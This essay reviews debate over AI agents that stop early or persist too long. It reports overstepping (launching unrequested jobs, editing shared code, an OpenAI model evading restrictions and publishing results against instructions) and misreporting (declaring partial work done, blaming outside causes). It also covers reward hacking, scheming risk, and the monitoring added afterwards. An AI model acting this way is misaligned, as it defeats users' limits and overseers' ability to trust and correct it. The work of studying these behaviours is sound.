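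Several AI companies hope to use AI for much of the research needed to make later AI systems safe. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that weak effort slows this work more than it slows capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. One reason, according to Alex Mallen in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, is that capabilities researchers can run an experiment and see whether a benchmark score rises, while much safety research consists of arguments and plans that are hard to check.

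Greenblatt worries about early stopping, but he also finds that models barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that no program can grade. He considers this clearly worse for safety than for capabilities. For the sloppiness and overselling he sees today, he thinks the difference between the harm to safety and the harm to capabilities is probably modest, but he expects it to grow as companies fix the problems that matter most commercially.

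When models try less hard, people also need a more capable model to get the same useful work. Greenblatt thinks the chance that a model will scheme, or secretly work against its developers, depends mostly on its underlying ability and less on how hard it has learned to try. A developer whose capable model doesn't try hard therefore takes on the risk without getting the full benefit for safety research.

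One objection is that models that stop early also slow capabilities research, which gives people more time to prepare. Mallen grants that this could make sloppy AI a net benefit if most progress on safety comes from slower AI development and human work. The extra time would also have to outweigh the harm sloppy AI does to society's understanding in general.

A made-up example shows how much depends on who does the safety work. Suppose weak effort slows capabilities research by 10% overall and cuts the output of AIs doing safety research by 30%, but doesn't affect human safety researchers. If humans would otherwise do a share h of the safety research, the total finished before AI reaches some dangerous level changes by a factor of

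(h + 0.7(1 − h)) / 0.9

Weak effort increases the amount of safety research finished in time only if humans do more than two-thirds of that research (h > 2/3). If humans do 90% of it, about 8% more gets finished in time. If they do 20%, about 16% less does. Weak effort from models could therefore be slightly helpful while people do most of the work, but harmful once AI does most of it.

Greenblatt expects AI to do nearly all safety research eventually. Past a certain level of capability, he thinks people will have to hand the work over to AI, perhaps very quickly, because humans won't be able to judge it. The hope is that the first systems to take over this research will be careful enough to make their successors safe. But working out how to do that is an open-ended, confusing task, the kind where he sees models making the least effort now.

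He calls the future he fears "Slopolis", in which even very capable AIs do poor work that looks good. At the start of 2025, he thought blatant reward hacking was the more likely problem. He now thinks Slopolis is more likely around the time AI fully automates AI research.

### A system that gets tired

Commenters on Greenblatt's account of early stopping suggested that the tendency makes people safer on balance, so developers shouldn't rush to train it out. They argue that, all else equal, something that gets tired is less dangerous than something that doesn't. A reader of his Redwood Research post suggested that low-effort work might reduce the risk of a model pursuing one objective at the expense of everything else.

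One commenter took early stopping as a sign that satisficers may arise more naturally than maximisers. A satisficer stops once a result is good enough, while a maximiser keeps looking for a better one. The difference matters if a model's goal is slightly wrong, because a maximiser will keep pursuing it for as long as it can.

However, under the stopping rule, a maximiser can also stop early if its reward includes a length penalty. It would keep going on a task where the gains stayed large. So if a length penalty causes models to stop early, their stopping is weak evidence that they are satisficers.

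Greenblatt answered that he didn't think the drive to stop made people safer, though he agreed that in its current form it adds little risk by itself. He is more worried about it as evidence of poor training incentives, which could be a large source of risk. He thinks it probably does slightly more harm on tasks that are harder to check. More generally, he tentatively thinks it is slightly bad when people get less out of current models than the models are capable of.

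Another commenter asked how lazy systems that only imitate work could carry out a takeover. Greenblatt replied that his concern is about AIs far more capable than today's, and that current models already try extremely hard on difficult tasks that are fairly easy to check. This is a good reason not to rely on laziness for safety, since a model that gives up on a philosophical argument may still work relentlessly on a task with a clear test of success, and some harmful tasks have such a test.

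Early stopping might be more reassuring in one respect. Safety researchers have long worried that an AI would resist shutdown because it couldn't achieve its goals once off. Greenblatt suggests that in the short run models may seek shutdown instead, but he expects this only in settings like those where training favoured stopping.

He also raises a concern about the models' own welfare. He says that being alive is a good state for animals, but that AIs might end up really wanting to stop, and that a strong preference against continuing to run would be somewhat concerning. One commenter disagreed and thought that models prefer to keep existing but eventually rest, with no task to do. Early stopping is weak evidence for either view, because training can make a model stop without giving it any preference about its own existence.

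### The case that current models are fairly well aligned

The main pushback on Greenblatt's April post came from an AI company employee in a comment on the online forum LessWrong. The employee is apparently Sam Marks, since another commenter calls him Sam and Greenblatt thanks Marks for his help with the post.

Marks accepts Greenblatt's description of the models and says the post convinced him that these problems are more common than he had thought. He later added that he had probably underestimated their importance too. But he objects that the post leaves out the good news. A few years ago, it seemed plausible that models as capable as today's would seek power, subvert their training or strategically cover up their mistakes, and Marks doesn't think current models do these things. The problems Greenblatt describes seem to him to come from learned rules of thumb rather than strategy, which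 makes them easier to detect and less likely to do harm beyond making the models less useful.

In rare instances, however, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took steps to conceal mistakes. Marks calls this terrifying to read, but he doubts the final version still does it.

Greenblatt agrees with much of this, including that current models are very unlikely to be scheming, but he doesn't find that very surprising. He tentatively estimates that in 2024 he would have given a roughly 2% chance that models at the level of Mythos would scheme, so evidence that they aren't scheming gives him little reason to change his mind.

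The two agree more about early stopping than the argument about alignment suggests. Marks doesn't think current models are aligned enough to automate safety research, and he worries that people will mishandle a period of very rapid progress because they failed to make AI good at tasks that are difficult to evaluate. He also thinks automated safety researchers as good as humans are now more likely to arrive before the scarier kinds of misalignment do. If he is right, the effort those systems put into hard-to-check research will matter a great deal, so his optimism is also a reason to fix early stopping on that work.

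Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, generally agreed with Marks. In Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he had written that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. He told Greenblatt that developers are making progress on the problems in the April post, but that the use of AI for high-stakes work is growing faster than those problems are shrinking.

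### Training that never rewards asking for help

The best argument against simply making models more persistent is that some of them already persist too much. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests how training could cause this. Suppose an agent has tried every legitimate way it knows to solve a coding task and failed. It can tell the user that it is stuck or look for an illegitimate way to pass. Training usually involves no real user, and if the developer hasn't simulated one, saying "I'm stuck" never earns a reward. Only continuing can, so the model may learn never to stop. As it becomes more capable, it gets better at finding small gaps in the grader.

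In the stopping rule, let p be the chance that further work will pass, whether legitimately or not. Admitting failure gets no reward, so continuing raises the expected reward whenever p is greater than the expected length penalty. If the length penalty applies only to successful runs, as in *FrogNano*, any chance of passing is normally enough to favor continuing. A design that helps prevent early stopping therefore also gives a struggling model less reason to ask for help.

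Tasks with no legitimate solution are probably common. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites an OpenAI audit of part of SWE-bench Verified, in which 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for features that the task description didn't mention. An agent can't reliably pass such a test by following the description. Training on tasks like these would reward any agent that found out what the grader checked for.

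Developers can add tasks that reward giving up. For example, they can ask an agent to fix a bug in a file that doesn't exist and reward it for saying so. But the agent will discover within a few steps that the file is missing. If no training task turns out to be impossible after 10 million tokens of work, the model may learn to admit defeat only on short tasks. Even a model that sensibly reported problems on long tasks at first could lose the habit, because training would never reward those reports.

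Simulated users may also be inconsistent. One company's tasks might reward an agent for asking a question that another company's tasks would penalise. If the model can't learn a general rule for when to return to the user, the habit least likely to be penalised in training may be to carry on with the task.

The essay acknowledges that all this is speculative, and its author has no direct evidence that simulated users are sloppy or inconsistent. AI companies could easily test the argument by checking how often their long training tasks reward an honest report of failure.

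### What persistent agents have done

Users have noticed Claude Opus 4.6 doing more than they asked. One, who works on AI models for weather forecasting, asked it for help running a model and said he would run it on another machine. Opus 4.6 began preparing to launch the job itself. Another time, it proposed rerunning an analysis and asked whether that sounded good. He answered "bye for now I'm busy", and it took this as permission to go ahead.

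His colleague had a more serious case. An agent changed a software library's shared code without asking because the library lacked a feature the agent would have used. The colleague believed he was using Opus 4.5, though the user suspects it may have been 4.6. He concedes that his own instructions could have been clearer, and a few anecdotes can't show how common such behaviour is. But Greenblatt has seen these same two models stop too early.

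OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes more serious incidents with an unreleased model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős, which shows how valuable persistence can be. But during limited use inside the company, it also took unwanted actions that the existing safety tests had missed. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it. In one case, the model published its results after OpenAI had told it to share them only on an internal channel.

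OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests based on the incidents, and added a monitor that examines the whole run, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something the user would not have approved. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged the rest to be low severity. On 20 July, it said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. That was a short period, and OpenAI was assessing its own work.

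In these incidents, stopping early would have been safer. A longer run also gives an agent more chances to do something unwanted. If the chance is a constant 2% per hour, the chance of it happening at least once in 13 hours is about 23%. Greenblatt found that cheating seems to become more common as agents put more work into a task, although this may partly be because large tasks have features that encourage cheating.

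Some ways of training models to persist might add a different risk. Greenblatt expects that companies may train on real users' work, partly to fix problems such as weak effort. He worries that long real-world tasks could teach a model to pursue the appearance of success over longer periods. For example, it might develop the goal of never being caught cheating. Mallen also notes that reducing sloppiness might directly increase the chance that a model develops ambitious long-term goals of its own.

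### How one model can stop early and go too far

If training teaches models never to stop on long tasks, it is strange that Greenblatt's agents stopped early. Part of the reason may be that a model gets no reward for saying it is stuck, but one that does part of the job and says it has finished may pass if the grader misses what it left out. Training could then teach a model both to avoid asking for help and to declare the work done too soon. This fits Greenblatt's observations that models virtually never volunteer that they may have done a poor job, and almost always claim success or blame the failure on something outside their control.

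The effect of a length penalty also depends on the type of obstacle. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 an hour. An agent blocked by a restriction has a score of 0 and a 20% chance of getting through in the next hour, which would earn the full reward of 1. Continuing adds 0.2 to its expected reward, more than the penalty, so it does better by continuing. Another agent has a working program that scores 0.8, and an hour of improvements would add only 0.02, so it does better by stopping. The first agent therefore learns to keep trying to get past the restriction when the user might want it to stop and ask, while the second learns to stop improving the program when the user might want it to continue.

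A length penalty also does little to discourage overstepping that takes only a few seconds, such as launching a job nobody asked for. It may even encourage an agent to act without permission if waiting for an answer would take more turns. Raising or lowering the penalty therefore wouldn't reliably prevent overstepping.

In both kinds of failure, the model gives too little weight to what the user said. Some models stop when the user has told them to continue, while others continue when they should stop, for example by optimising after hearing that a project was cancelled. Greenblatt thinks overstepping is related to the problems he describes or has a similar cause.

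OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which suggests that forgetting is part of the problem. Training this ability helped the model stay aligned for longer. For safety, following instructions reliably probably matters more than how long a model works by default. A model would be both more persistent and safer than the ones Greenblatt used if it kept working until it met the user's criterion, stayed within the user's limits, and asked when the two conflicted. Only making a model reluctant to stop could make it more dangerous as well as more useful.

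### Whether commercial pressure will fix it

Customers don't want agents that leave work unfinished, so companies have good reason to fix early stopping whether or not it matters for safety. Greenblatt gave a roughly 70% chance that, within a year of April 2026, the problems he described would either be greatly reduced or no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. Both figures cover overselling and cheating as well as early stopping.

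About half of that year has passed, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 a few days after the post, and one commenter found that it had improved on some of the problems, particularly the tendency to do only part of the work. The commenter had also heard, from a company that supplies Anthropic with training tasks, that Anthropic had already issued new rules to prevent some of the behaviour. But *SkillHorizon* found that some later models from other companies still abandoned long lists of work with most of their allowance unused.

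Greenblatt's forecasts are about tasks that push each new model close to its limits, as his own tasks did with Opus 4.6. An agent that finished everything he assigned in April might still stop early on a project ten times as large. A company that tests each new model on the same tasks could therefore report steady improvement while users who give each one harder work see little change.

He is more doubtful that commercial pressure will fix the problem for the work that is hardest to check. Companies might collect good training data for the parts of AI research that are easy to verify, or make models so good at raising measurable scores that nothing else is necessary. Either would satisfy many customers but do little for safety research that is hard to check. Better ways to supervise work on which experts mostly agree would help with some safety research, but not enough to justify handing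 all of it over to models. He is most hopeful about general methods that carry good behaviour over from easy tasks to hard ones. If the models aren't scheming, he thinks these methods would probably solve most or all of the problem.

One reply to his pessimism is that customers can notice quality they can't explain. A reader of the post said he would probably notice if a new model made all his apps more pleasant to use, even if he couldn't say what had changed. Another reader pointed out that some work is only hard to check at first. A strategy memo may be impossible to judge today but fairly easy in six months, once its predictions have come true or failed. Companies could train on those delayed results. Delayed results wouldn't help much with questions such as whether an AI safety plan is sound, because experts may still disagree years later.

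Greenblatt expects the problems to persist on hard-to-check tasks, so he wants safety researchers to concentrate on the hardest of these and leave ordinary software engineering to the AI companies. Improving models at ordinary software engineering mostly makes those companies more successful, which he thinks is bad because it speeds up progress in AI capabilities.

Another commenter on the post worried that if a fix for the laziness appeared to work, it would remove a visible warning, and people might then trust AI with safety research that it still can't do. People can see when a model isn't trying, even on fairly easy tasks, but it is much harder to see when a model is trying and isn't good enough at safety research, especially if its solutions look right to humans and to the model itself.
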